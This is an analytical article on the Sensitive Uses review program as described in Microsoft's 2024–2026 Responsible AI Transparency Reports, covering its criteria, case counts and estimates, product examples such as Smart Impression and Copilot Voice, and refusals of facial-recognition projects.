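# Sensitive Uses in Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports, 2024 and 2025

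## The reviews and the reports that describe them

Microsoft requires its employees to report certain uses of AI to an internal program called Sensitive Uses, run by the Office of Responsible AI, which sets AI policy for the whole company. Specialists in the program review each reported project and can set conditions that its developers must meet. Since May 2024, Microsoft has published an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report, and each edition has a few pages on these reviews. Across the editions, those pages give some counts and percentages, describe individual products, and list the topics of some internal guidance. The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what brings a project into the review and which other Microsoft review produces its own numbers.

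### What makes a use sensitive

A project falls under Sensitive Uses because of what it could do to people, whatever kind of AI it contains. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists three criteria, with an example of each:

- The system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities. The example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- The system could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
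- The system could restrict or undermine people's human rights. The example is computer vision (software that interprets camera images) in public spaces, where it could limit the right to assemble.

A product qualifies for the program if its intended use or foreseeable misuse meets even one criterion, and the harm only has to be possible. The safety alert system in the workplace example is meant to prevent injuries, but it qualifies because people who rely on it could get hurt if it misses a hazard. A product's presence in the program is therefore not evidence that anyone at Microsoft judged it harmful.

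The criteria have changed. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page that seems to describe an earlier arrangement, limits the first category to uses of AI that might directly lead to someone being denied a service such as credit, housing, insurance, schooling, a job or healthcare. The current wording also covers consequential effects short of a denial. All three transparency reports use the current criteria, so their annual figures use the same definition. The running totals go back to 2019, so they may include cases counted under a different definition.

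### One case, step by step

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes how one product, Copilot for Security, went through the process. This generative AI tool produces mostly text and helps security analysts investigate and respond to cyberattacks.

Its developers started with a Responsible AI Impact Assessment, a document in which a team sets out the harms its system might cause and how it plans to reduce them. The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI systems, requires this assessment. A Responsible AI Champion, an employee who acts as the local expert on those rules, helped the team. During the assessment, the team saw that the product might meet the Sensitive Uses threshold and submitted it early in development.

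The Sensitive Uses team then confirmed that the product met the criteria, though Microsoft does not say which criterion applied. This step affects how to read the figures, because a submission is at first only a product team's guess that its project qualifies. Microsoft does not report how many submissions drop out at this step.

In the consultation that followed, the reviewers, the developers and the Champion worked out the main risks together, including that analysts could encounter offensive or otherwise harmful content while working. The developers asked subject experts whether their safeguards made sense, and changed the wording inside the product to discourage analysts from relying on it too heavily. They also had to keep monitoring the tool as Microsoft released it in phases, and dealt with responsible AI problems weekly.

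The hardest cases go to a further stage, the Sensitive Uses Panel. Its members come from Microsoft's research, policy and engineering organisations and have expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. Microsoft does not say whether Copilot for Security went to the Panel.

A review ends with requirements written for the particular project. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, these often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard, which sets the baseline for AI systems in general. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019, published a revised one in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and had rebuilt the whole document by the time of its 2026 report. Because the Standard changes, a requirement that went beyond it in one year could be an ordinary rule a few years later.

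A review can also end in a refusal. Microsoft's fullest account of one is on the training page. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. At that time, a Champion and the Office of Responsible AI gathered the facts and looked to similar past cases for guidance. They passed difficult cases to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. The full committee was the next level up, followed by the company's senior leadership.

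The working group decided each of the three purposes separately. It declined to support the traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from a wrong match, and the customer dropped that use. The group allowed a proof of concept for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control over the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before going further. One customer request thus produced three submissions and two different outcomes, which a count of cases alone would not show.

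### Restricted and unsupported uses

Microsoft has two other labels that sound like stronger or weaker versions of "sensitive". It defines them in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it submitted in April 2025 to a voluntary reporting scheme led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

*Restricted* uses are those on which the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the AI at all. The Office updates its list of these uses from time to time. For example, when the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restricted uses to keep its teams from building or deploying systems for them.

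*Unsupported* uses are foreseeable uses for which a team did not design or evaluate its system, or which Microsoft advises customers to avoid. Product teams consider these uses in the impact assessment. The label is specific to each product, so a use that is unsupported in one system may be the main purpose of another.

Employees must notify the Office of Responsible AI of *sensitive* uses and complete extra steps. These uses can still be approved, and most of the examples in the transparency reports are products that Microsoft later released. The number of Sensitive Uses cases is therefore the number of projects that employees submitted for review, not the number of uses that Microsoft prohibits.

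### The program's dates and names

Microsoft set up the Sensitive Uses program in 2017, but its published totals cover only 2019 onward, so they leave out anything the program handled in its first two years. Microsoft's 2024 report gives both dates alongside a total of over 900 submissions and does not explain the difference.

The 2024 report calls the program the "Sensitive Uses program". The 2025 report calls it the "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program", because the same team also writes provisional advice on new kinds of AI before formal policy exists. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) keeps the longer name but also describes a separate Emerging Technologies program launched in 2025, although the team had already drafted such advice in 2024. The case counts cover projects that employees submitted for review, not the advisory work.

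### The three reports

| Edition | Published | Foreword signed by | Period of the annual Sensitive Uses figures | Main pages on Sensitive Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | 1 May 2024 | Brad Smith, vice chair and president; Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer | 2023 | 20–21 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | June 2025 | Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president; Natasha Crampton | 2024 | 34–37 |
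| Microsoft, 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Natasha Crampton | July 2025 to June 2026 | 28–29 |

The 2024 and 2025 editions report by calendar year and the 2026 edition by a year that starts in July, so no annual figure covers January to June 2025. Cases from those six months appear only in the running total since 2019, which Microsoft updated in the 2026 edition.

The 2024 and 2025 reports put the Sensitive Uses pages in a chapter on how Microsoft decides to release generative AI, which can also mislead readers because the program reviews AI of every type. The 2026 edition puts them in a broader chapter on developing, releasing and operating AI.

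### Whether the White House asked for them

Microsoft wrote in *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts* (2024), the post that launched the first report, that its promise of an annual report went further than the White House Voluntary Commitments, a set of pledges it and other leading AI companies made in July 2023. Some press coverage treated the report as one of those pledges. Nguyen (2024), in the Quartz business news article *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, described it as part of Microsoft's commitments after signing the White House agreement.

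The documents support Microsoft's account. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, but none is to publish an annual report on a company's AI program. The closest is the sixth, under which companies publish a report on every significant new model they release, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, and effects on fairness and bias. It applies only to models more powerful overall than any released by mid-2023, including GPT-4. Under the first commitment, companies will use "transparency reports" to disclose how they test their models for dangerous behaviour. This phrase may have started the confusion, but it refers to the sixth commitment's reports on individual models.

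Microsoft (2023) committed to the annual report in a longer list of its own, dated 19 July 2023. The thirteenth of its 14 commitments is a yearly report on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI. The White House text allowed individual companies to add such pledges. Later that year, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) again distinguished the White House commitments from those it had made independently, and repeated the promise of an annual report.

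Nguyen's wording is accurate if "commitments" means everything Microsoft promised that month. But Microsoft itself set the terms of its promise to publish an annual report, and the White House agreement did not require that report or any figures on Sensitive Uses.

### The other review, and its much larger numbers

Microsoft also reviews generative AI products before it releases them. This is a separate process, and its counts are easy to mistake for Sensitive Uses figures.

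Microsoft gave an early description of its reviews in its update for the UK summit. It said that since 2021, a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4, had reviewed the most advanced models before their first release or later deployment. Microsoft then separately reviewed how safely the model behaved inside a finished product, where developers can add more safeguards. The 2024 report describes this kind of product review under the heading "Deployment safety". Teams assessed and reduced the risks of their product, and senior experts checked the results and could demand more before launch. The 2025 report uses the same heading. In 2026 the heading is "Generative AI technology reviews", and employees now answer a short set of factual questions that automatically route their product to the requirements for its level of risk.

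The two processes have different triggers. Generative AI products go to release review when their developers want to launch them, even if the stakes are low. An office assistant that gains support for another language, for example, would need only this review. Projects go to Sensitive Uses if they could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, even if they are custom systems for a single customer and contain no generative AI. A conventional machine-learning system that ranks patients for treatment would therefore need only the Sensitive Uses review.

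Many products need to go through both the release process and Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft's 2024 report describes the two as integrated and says that teams must identify high-impact uses of generative AI for additional expert review. Since generative AI accounts for most of the recent Sensitive Uses cases, the overlap is probably large. Microsoft does not publish how many products go through both, so adding the two counts would count an unknown number of products twice.

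For July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and just over 450 Sensitive Uses cases. Anyone who mistook the first count for the second would overstate the Sensitive Uses caseload more than fivefold. The 2026 edition gives both numbers side by side, which makes the mistake fairly easy to avoid.

The 2025 report makes it much easier than the 2024 report to mistake the number of release reviews for the number of Sensitive Uses cases. It gives a figure of more than 1,300 "cases submitted" in 2024, which covers only release reviews. Nine pages later, it uses the same words for projects that went to Sensitive Uses, with a percentage for generative AI but no total. A takeaway from the report, repeated in the launch post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), also blurs the distinction by covering high-risk uses and generative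 AI releases in a single sentence about oversight.

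## How many cases, and how many involved generative AI

Employees submitted 300 projects to Sensitive Uses in 2023, and the program handled more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft has not published a number for the 18 months in between, but subtracting the published totals suggests that the program handled about 550 cases in that period, or roughly 367 a year. Microsoft did report that 77% of cases in 2024 involved generative AI, up from nearly 70% in 2023. If the estimate is right, generative AI probably accounts for all of the growth between 2023 and mid-2025, while cases about other kinds of AI stayed roughly level.

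### The published figures

The earliest total comes from Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper dated 25 May 2023 that mostly proposes laws for AI. All later figures come from the three transparency reports. The table gives the exact wording because Microsoft keeps changing what it calls a case.

| Source | Period | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 2019 to May 2023 | roughly 600 | "completed roughly 600 sensitive use case reviews" |
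| Microsoft, 2023 | Late June 2022 to May 2023 | almost 150 | "almost 150 such reviews taking place in the last 11 months" |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Since 2019 | over 900 | "has received over 900 submissions" |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 2023 | 300 | "300 in 2023 alone" |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 2023 | nearly 70% generative | "nearly 70 percent of cases were related to generative AI" |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 2024 | 77% generative | "77% of consultations focused on generative AI"; "accounting for 77% of the cases"; "involved leveraging a generative model" |
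| Microsoft, 2026 | Since 2019 | over 1,900 | "has processed over 1,900 submissions" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | 450+ | "450+ from July 2025 to June 2026" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 30% agentic | "Computer Use Agents (CUA), agentic AI experiences, or autonomy in productivity contexts" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 30% custom | "custom solutions developed for customers" |
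| Microsoft, 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 21% of the custom cases | "related to healthcare and life sciences" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | 10% of the custom cases | "related to financial services" |

The 2025 report does not give a total number of cases. It states the 77% figure three times, in wordings that differ slightly in meaning. For example, a hospital scheduling tool that uses a language model only to phrase its reminders "involves" a generative model but hardly "focuses on" one. Microsoft probably made a single count and described it loosely, in which case it is safer to assume the broader meaning.

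The word used for a case matters more when it changes between reports, because submissions could outnumber completed reviews if some do not qualify. In its 2026 report, however, Microsoft uses "submissions", "reviews" and "cases" on different pages for the same count of 450+. This suggests that the company treats the words as interchangeable, or that nearly all submissions are reviewed.

Microsoft also gave the program's founding year as 2019 in the 2023 paper, but as 2017 in the later reports. If 2019 is correct, the running totals cover the program's whole history.

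### Estimating the missing 18 months

The 2026 total makes it possible to estimate how many cases arrived between January 2024 and June 2025:

- 1,900 (since 2019) − 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) − 900 (2019 to 2023) = 550 cases
- 550 cases ÷ 1.5 years ≈ 367 cases a year

This is an inference from rounded numbers. "Over 900" could mean up to 999, "over 1,900" up to 1,999, and "450+" up to 499. The result could therefore be anywhere from 402 cases (268 a year) to 649 (433 a year). The program's annual caseload probably rose above 2023's 300 cases, but the published figures do not prove it. If every value within the rounding is equally likely, the chance that the true rate was below 300 is about 4%.

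The estimate could also be too low because Microsoft counted submissions *received* in 2024 but submissions *processed* in 2026. If that difference is real, the 550 leaves out any projects still waiting for review in June 2025.

A bigger uncertainty is when each running total stops. Microsoft published the 2024 report on 1 May 2024 and did not give an end date for its "over 900". If that total runs to the end of April 2024, the 550 missing cases arrived in 14 months, or about 471 a year. A rise over 2023 would then be certain, since even the lowest number that fits the rounding gives about 345 a year. But the caseload would have jumped in 2024 and then stayed about level, instead of climbing steadily to the 450+ of 2025–26.

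The 2023 paper provides a weak check on this. If the count of 900 stops at December 2023, the program had received about 600 submissions by the end of 2022. At the pace Microsoft described, about 70 more should have arrived by late May 2023, yet Microsoft reported roughly 600 reviews at that point. If the count instead runs to April 2024, the total at the end of 2022 was nearer 500, and the two publications are consistent. But the December cutoff is also consistent with the paper if several dozen submissions were still under review in May 2023 or had failed to qualify, so the check does not settle the question.

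The 2026 total may also include cases from after the reported year, because Microsoft published that report on 1 September. If "over 1,900" includes July and August 2026, about 75 of those cases should be left out of the estimate for the missing period. That would lower the estimate to 475 cases, or about 317 a year, assuming the 900 stops at December 2023.

One comparison shows growth without any of these assumptions. The program completed almost 150 reviews in the 11 months to late May 2023, a rate of about 164 a year, and handled more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Both periods start at nearly the same point in the year, and Microsoft describes both numbers as reviews. The annual caseload therefore grew to about 2.7 times its earlier level in three years.

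### Turning the percentages into counts

In 2023, nearly 70% of the 300 cases, or about 210, involved generative AI, and about 90 involved other kinds of AI. Applying the 77% share to the estimate of 367 cases a year gives about 280 generative AI cases and about 85 others.

| Period | All cases, per year | Generative | Other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | about 150 | not published | not published |
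| 2023 | 300 | about 210 | about 90 |
| January 2024–June 2025 | about 367 | about 280 | about 85 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | 450+ | not published | not published |

Only the 300 and the 450+ are Microsoft's own numbers; the rest are inferences. The third row is weaker still because it applies the 77% for calendar 2024 to the 367, an average that includes the first half of 2025. The rounding also matters, since the non-generative cases would have fallen to about 62 at 268 cases a year, but risen to about 100 at 433.

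The counts suggest that Microsoft's reviewers saw about as many non-generative systems as before, such as those that rank patients or recognise faces, plus about 70 more generative ones a year. The generative share rose from nearly 70% to 77%, so the non-generative share fell by almost a quarter, from just over 30% to 23%. That fall probably reflects the added generative cases rather than a large drop in the number of non-generative ones.

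The larger drop in conventional cases may have come earlier. The program received about 150 submissions a year from 2019 to 2022 (or about 125, if the total of 900 runs to April 2024). Most of these presumably involved conventional AI, because Microsoft first brought generative products to its customers in 2023, according to the foreword of its 2024 report. In 2023, only about 90 cases were non-generative. Perhaps teams had started to use language models for projects that would previously have used conventional machine learning. Microsoft has not published the breakdown for earlier years needed to test this.

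### Why the generative share does not measure risk

In its 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that the predominance of generative AI in its consultations "underscores its growing impact". The 77% figure is reasonable evidence that generative AI takes up most of the reviewers' time, but not that generative systems are more dangerous than other kinds.

The generative share of cases depends heavily on how many of Microsoft's AI projects are generative. If 77% of all its AI projects in 2024 were generative, those projects would have been exactly as likely as any others to reach Sensitive Uses. If only half were generative, they would have been more than three times as likely. Microsoft does not publish the total number of its AI projects, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

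The number of cases also depends on which projects employees notice and report. Teams launching generative products must look for high-impact uses during the release review, which gives them a prompt to submit a case that teams with conventional systems don't get. Some of the difference between generative and conventional case numbers could therefore come from how well Microsoft catches each kind.

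A product can qualify for review because of the type of technology it uses. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities. The three published criteria concern harm to people and do not mention agents. If reviewers now treat autonomy as a reason for review, that will help raise the share of agentic cases, even if the products are no more harmful than before.

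Finally, each case counts once, regardless of how serious the potential harm is. A tool that drafts patient leaflets and a system that identifies people in a public square would each add one to the total. Microsoft publishes no breakdown of cases by severity, qualifying criterion, or review outcome.

### Three trends in 2024

Microsoft named three trends among the 2024 cases, but gave a number only for the first.

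Microsoft reported more cases involving generative AI, which made up 77% of the total. It said the generative systems increasingly handled images and audio, and that many of the more recent cases involved agents. Its example is "generative orchestration", in which software passes information between a user, one or more models, and outside tools and data. Microsoft did not say how many cases involved multimodal or agentic systems.

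Microsoft received a growing share of its submissions from health and life sciences, and more from this field than from any other. They were typically administrative and decision-support tools for health professionals, or educational tools for patients. Many met two of the criteria at once, because a system can affect both a person's access to care and their physical safety. Reviewers often focused on how to test accuracy, in the laboratory and after release, and on how to keep users from relying too much on the output. Cases came from almost every industry, so health may not have made up a majority.

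Microsoft claimed a rise in the *number* of cases about scientific research. These included work of the kind that produced MatterGen, a Microsoft tool that generates designs for new materials. Because such research can have many later applications, reviewers usually started with a detailed threat model, an account of how someone could misuse the work, and used it to design safeguards. For health, Microsoft claimed a rise in the *share* of cases instead. When the total is growing, a category's number can rise while its share falls, as would have happened if scientific cases had gone from 15 out of 300 to 17 out of 367.

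### The 2026 breakdown

The 2026 report's pages on Sensitive Uses no longer give a generative share and instead cover agents and custom work. More than 30% of the 450+ cases, or at least 135, involved computer use agents (AI that operates a computer as a person would), other agentic products, or autonomy in office software. These systems generally run on generative models, so the generative share was presumably at least 30%. That minimum is too low to show whether the share rose or fell after 2024.

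Nearly 30% of the cases, or about 135, involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. A custom system can also be an agent, so adding the custom and agentic percentages could count some cases twice.

Microsoft reported that nearly 21% of the custom cases concerned healthcare and life sciences, which is about 28 cases, or 6% of the whole caseload. Another 10% of the custom cases, about 13, concerned financial services. Neither number includes Microsoft's own products. For example, Copilot Health, which answers consumers' health questions using their medical records, also went through a Sensitive Uses review but isn't counted in the 21%. Health's share of all cases was therefore higher than 6%, by an unknown amount. Comparing the 21% with the 2025 report's statement about health would not show whether the field had grown or shrunk.

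As a result, the generative AI share is the only category with a percentage for the whole caseload in two of the three reports, and none has one in all three. The first half of 2025 has no annual figures and no breakdown by technology or industry.

### The release review's counts

The release review's caseload is much larger than that of Sensitive Uses and has also grown faster. Microsoft counted more than 1,300 release cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026, an increase of about 90%. Over roughly the same time, the Sensitive Uses caseload rose by perhaps a quarter, from an estimated 367 a year to more than 450.

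The gap in growth makes sense given what counts as a release case. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that more teams were coming back to replace an existing product's model, add images or audio, or support more languages. One product can therefore generate several release cases. Most of these changes would not affect whether the product could seriously harm someone, so they would add little to the Sensitive Uses count. The 2026 figure also includes individual features, not only whole products. The near-doubling is a poor measure of how many new products Microsoft launched, and a worse measure of how many high-stakes uses it took on.

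The 2026 report also gives nearly the same percentage of agentic AI cases for both reviews. In a summary of the year's work, Microsoft wrote that 30% of the nearly 2,500 release cases related to agentic AI. On two other pages, it gave the agentic share of Sensitive Uses cases as "over 30%" or "more than 30%". These could both be true, but Microsoft may have applied the Sensitive Uses percentage to the wrong total in the summary. The Sensitive Uses figure is more reliable because it appears twice and comes with a description of what Microsoft counted as agentic. Thirty percent of the release cases would be about 750 agentic cases, compared with about 135 for Sensitive Uses.

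## The case examples and the guidance on new technologies

In its 2024 and 2025 reports, Microsoft described three Sensitive Uses reviews in detail, all of products that were later released. It gave numerical results only for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists, and these measure how often doctors accepted the drafts rather than how often the drafts were right. Microsoft named the topics of its provisional guidance on new technologies but did not include the text.

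| Example | Report | Risk | Main safeguard | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Security | 2024 | Analysts encounter offensive or malicious material | The tool shows such material on request | No figures |
| Workplace-benefits chatbot (an illustration) | 2024 | False statements about an employee | Limits on topics and on access to data | None |
| Copilot Voice | 2025 | The system imitates a real person's voice | A block on output that strays from the approved voices | No figures |
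| Smart Impression | 2025 | A draft does not match the radiologist's findings | The radiologist must review and sign each draft | Acceptance rates |
| MatterGen | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### Security analysts and a benefits chatbot

Most consumer chatbots can filter out offensive text and malicious code, but a security analyst may need to read both because they can be evidence of an attack. Microsoft wrote in its 2024 report that the Copilot for Security team therefore let analysts see harmful material when they ask for it. The tool also suggests next steps, but the analysts decide what to do. The developers refined their measures of grounding, meaning how closely the output follows the source material. Microsoft concluded that the process had made the product more secure and trustworthy, but published no grounding scores or other measurements.

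The second 2024 example is an illustration that Microsoft did not tie to a named product. Microsoft's reviewers had noticed that chatbots could give realistic but wrong answers to questions outside their source material. Such an answer might wrongly attribute an action to someone. For example, a chatbot that explains workplace benefits should not answer a question about an employee's performance if it has no information about that.

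Microsoft listed several ways to prevent this. Developers can write standing instructions that limit which questions the chatbot answers, make sure its answers are based on the right sources, and isolate private data. The first two mainly stop the chatbot from inventing a performance review. Isolating private data also helps prevent it from showing a real review to the wrong person.

### Copilot Voice

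Copilot Voice, which Microsoft launched in October 2024, lets people talk with its consumer chatbot using the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, the Sensitive Uses team coordinated red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Internal and external testers tested both the underlying model and the finished product, with and without extra safeguards. Testing with and without the safeguards can show which problems come from the model and which the safeguards fail to stop.

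The developers then measured the risks on a larger scale. They collected conversations between human evaluators and Copilot Voice, and used language models to generate more conversations designed to break its rules. They used other language models to evaluate the results, and human labellers checked those evaluations by reading the text or listening to the audio. The tests covered voice imitation, spoken attempts to get around the safeguards, and the reproduction of other people's content.

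To prevent imitation, the developers added a mechanism that blocks any output that differs significantly from the approved voices users can choose. It doesn't need a list of every voice to protect. If the system started to copy the user's own voice, for instance, the output would probably sound unlike all the approved voices and be blocked. The mechanism would be less useful if the person being imitated happened to sound like an approved voice. Microsoft did not publish how often the mechanism fails or how often it blocks harmless speech.

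None of the Sensitive Uses examples has before-and-after figures, but Microsoft published some for a similar risk elsewhere in the same report. Its Phi-4 multimodal model, which went through the separate release review, inferred sensitive attributes such as personality or country of origin from speakers' voices in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. The 2024 report also has before-and-after figures for Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, which went through the release review too. Changes to the instructions behind it raised its pass rate on relevant questions from 88.6% to 95.7%.

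### Smart Impression

A radiologist's report has a findings section, which describes what the radiologist sees on a scan, and an impression, which summarises the important points and recommendations. Other doctors use the impression to decide on care. Smart Impression, a feature of the PowerScribe One set of tools for radiologists, uses a language model to draft the impression from the findings.

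The main risk Microsoft described in its 2025 report is ungrounded content, such as a draft that mentions a problem the radiologist never recorded. The developers tested for this in every release cycle with automated checks and practising radiologists. They tracked discrepancies such as extra findings and missing anatomical locations.

The developers added several safeguards to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements. The feature is off by default, so radiologists have to request a draft with a button or voice command. They then see an instruction to check the draft for accuracy, and they can edit or discard it. No draft can enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and signed it. Radiologists can also report problems, and customers receive documentation on the tool's limits.

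Microsoft first gave the tool to a small group in a private preview, which covered 40,000 reports by over 100 radiologists at community hospitals, private practices and university hospitals in the United States. In two rounds of interviews and three site visits, radiologists said the results were acceptable for real work, saved time and reduced mental effort. The developers used this feedback to improve the model before a wider public preview.

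By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. The second figure must include the first, since the two add up to more than 100%. So radiologists made minor edits to about a quarter of the drafts, and heavily edited or discarded slightly more than a quarter. These rates come from the public preview and can't be applied to the 40,000 private-preview reports. Microsoft did not publish the number of drafts in the public preview.

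The acceptance rate can also understate or overstate accuracy. A radiologist might rewrite a correct draft because they prefer other wording, which would lower the rate, or miss an error and sign the draft, which would raise it. If 20 out of 1,000 drafts put a finding on the wrong side of the body and radiologists caught 15 of them, the other five would enter patients' records and count as accepted drafts.

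The drafts in the sample may also have come from easier cases than average, because radiologists have to request each draft and may not do so when a case is complicated. Microsoft did not say what share of reports used the feature.

The developers could probably have published an error rate, because they were already tracking discrepancies. Microsoft wrote that the tool improves the "speed and accuracy" of writing impressions, but gave no figure for either. A better test of accuracy would have independent radiologists check the signed impressions for errors and compare them with impressions that doctors wrote without the tool. The acceptance rates are still evidence that many radiologists found the drafts good enough to keep, which matters for a product meant to save time.

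### What the selection can show

The 2025 report gives much less detail about its scientific example, the materials-design tool MatterGen. It names possible uses in batteries, magnets and fuel cells, but does not explicitly say that MatterGen went through a review. Nor does it say which misuses worried any reviewers or what they required.

That leaves three detailed examples from two years in which the program probably received more than 600 cases. Microsoft chose them, presumably not at random. They show what kinds of conditions a review may produce, but not what a typical review looks like or how often reviews change a product.

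It is also hard to tell what the reviews added. Microsoft linked the Smart Impression safeguards to the reviewers' requirements, but for Copilot for Security it described only the continued monitoring as required. For Copilot Voice, it did not separate the reviewers' requirements from the developers' own ideas.

Several of the safeguards are also standard practice. In its 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that it designs its generative applications so that people can review the output, and that it provides documentation and collects feedback. Smart Impression might therefore have had most of its listed safeguards without a Sensitive Uses review. The more unusual measures, such as showing harmful material to security analysts on request and comparing Copilot's speech with a set of approved voices, are better evidence that the reviews led to tailored solutions. But the developers might have thought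 of these without a review too.

Microsoft's 2026 report adds two detailed examples, again of products it released. For the office agent Copilot Cowork, reviewers worried about inaccurate or harmful output and about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a web page or document. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, much like the hypothetical benefits chatbot from 2024. Microsoft reported that testing showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but did not say how much higher or compared with what.

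The reviewers and developers of Copilot Health, the other 2026 example, identified two main risks: answers might not rest on credible sources, or might miss important context. For example, a person who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long flight. The developers used a published framework to pick credible sources, and designed the tool to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped to evaluate it. This indicates how much effort Microsoft put into testing, but the report does not include the clinicians' ratings or an error rate.

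### Refusals and restrictions

The Sensitive Uses pages of the 2024 and 2025 reports contain no example of a project that Microsoft refused or a team withdrew. They also don't describe any disagreement between reviewers and developers. In every detailed example, the team found a risk, added safeguards and released the product.

Microsoft had been more open about refusals in *Governing AI*, its 2023 policy paper. It wrote that it had declined to build and deploy some applications after Sensitive Uses reviews. Its example was a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. Microsoft turned down the deal. The technology would have had to work in uncontrolled conditions, and the company also concluded from the review that society needed to debate this use and pass laws first.

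This resembles the case on Microsoft's training page, where reviewers declined to support facial recognition at traffic stops. The two accounts may concern the same police agency, so they may not be separate refusals. Microsoft (2021) also singled out facial recognition as a sensitive application in the post *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*.

A review can also lead Microsoft to restrict who may use a product. Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. It can help people who are about to lose their voice, but impostors can also use it. Microsoft (2022) explained in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* that its reviews, including Sensitive Uses, led it to restrict access, define acceptable uses, and add technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. The 2023 paper adds that the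 product went through several Sensitive Uses reviews as Microsoft made it more widely available.

Microsoft may have continued to refuse projects even though the later reports describe no refusals. It might have left them out because a cancelled project would seem out of place in chapters about releasing generative AI. Confidentiality could be another reason, but not a complete one, because the 2023 paper described the police case without naming the customer. Microsoft could have done the same in 2024 and 2025, or published only the number of refusals.

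### How early-steer guidance works

Reviewing one project at a time is inefficient when many teams face the same new problem. The Sensitive Uses team's provisional advice on new technologies, which Microsoft calls early-steer guidance, can help many teams at once. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, the team looks for signals in its cases, works with researchers and product strategists, and follows new developments in AI, then turns what it learns into practical recommendations.

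The guidance can later serve as a basis for formal policy. The Office of Responsible AI chooses which policies to develop, based on sources such as new laws, product plans and the results of earlier reviews. It consults researchers, engineers and lawyers while a separate engineering team prepares tools and technical instructions. Product teams then learn about the new rules before those rules take effect. The early-steer guidance also informs Microsoft's positions on public policy.

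In 2024, the team drafted guidance on audio-based systems, image editing and agentic AI. The 2025 report doesn't include the text, so readers can't tell what Microsoft advised or whether engineers had to follow it. It also doesn't say whether the team finished all three drafts that year.

Copilot Voice went through review in the year that the team drafted its audio guidance, but Microsoft did not say that one led to the other. It did report such a link for an older policy, Limited Access, which it called an outcome of the Sensitive Uses process in its 2023 paper. Under this policy, customers must apply to use certain sensitive AI services and disclose how they plan to use them. In its 2022 post, Microsoft also wrote that it would use what it had learned from Custom Neural Voice to put similar controls on facial recognition.

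### From provisional advice to formal rules

By 2026, Microsoft had written guidance on more topics and had formal rules for some of them.

| Topic | Work in 2024, from the 2025 report | Later status, from the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and image editing | Draft guidance | Not listed separately; guidance covers "multimodal capabilities" |
| Agentic AI | Draft guidance | Guidance, plus requirements in the Responsible AI Standard |
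| Memory | Not listed | Guidance, plus revised policies and practices |
| Computer use agents | Not listed | Guidance |
| Social and emotional interactions | Not listed | Sensitive Interactions Policy |

Agentic AI is the clearest example of a topic that moved from provisional advice to formal policy. Microsoft's 2026 report describes a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, with core requirements that apply broadly and scenario requirements for particular situations, including agentic AI. The company also developed new methods for finding threats to agents, such as attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory, and added these methods to the Standard. This fits the process Microsoft described in 2025, but the company did not say how much of the 2024 draft it kept in the new rules.

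The Emerging Technologies program writes early-steer guidance on capabilities such as computer use and memory, which lets an AI system keep information about a person between conversations. According to the 2026 report, the Standard's new structure makes it easier for this guidance to inform formal requirements.

Microsoft did name one influence on its rules for memory, writing that it had refined its policies and practices by building on the findings of a workshop with outside experts. It held the workshop with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, and others, to discuss how AI products create, store and use memories. The 2026 report cites the Center's *A Roadmap For Responsible Approaches to AI Memory*, which is public and may give some idea of what the experts discussed, but isn't Microsoft's internal guidance.

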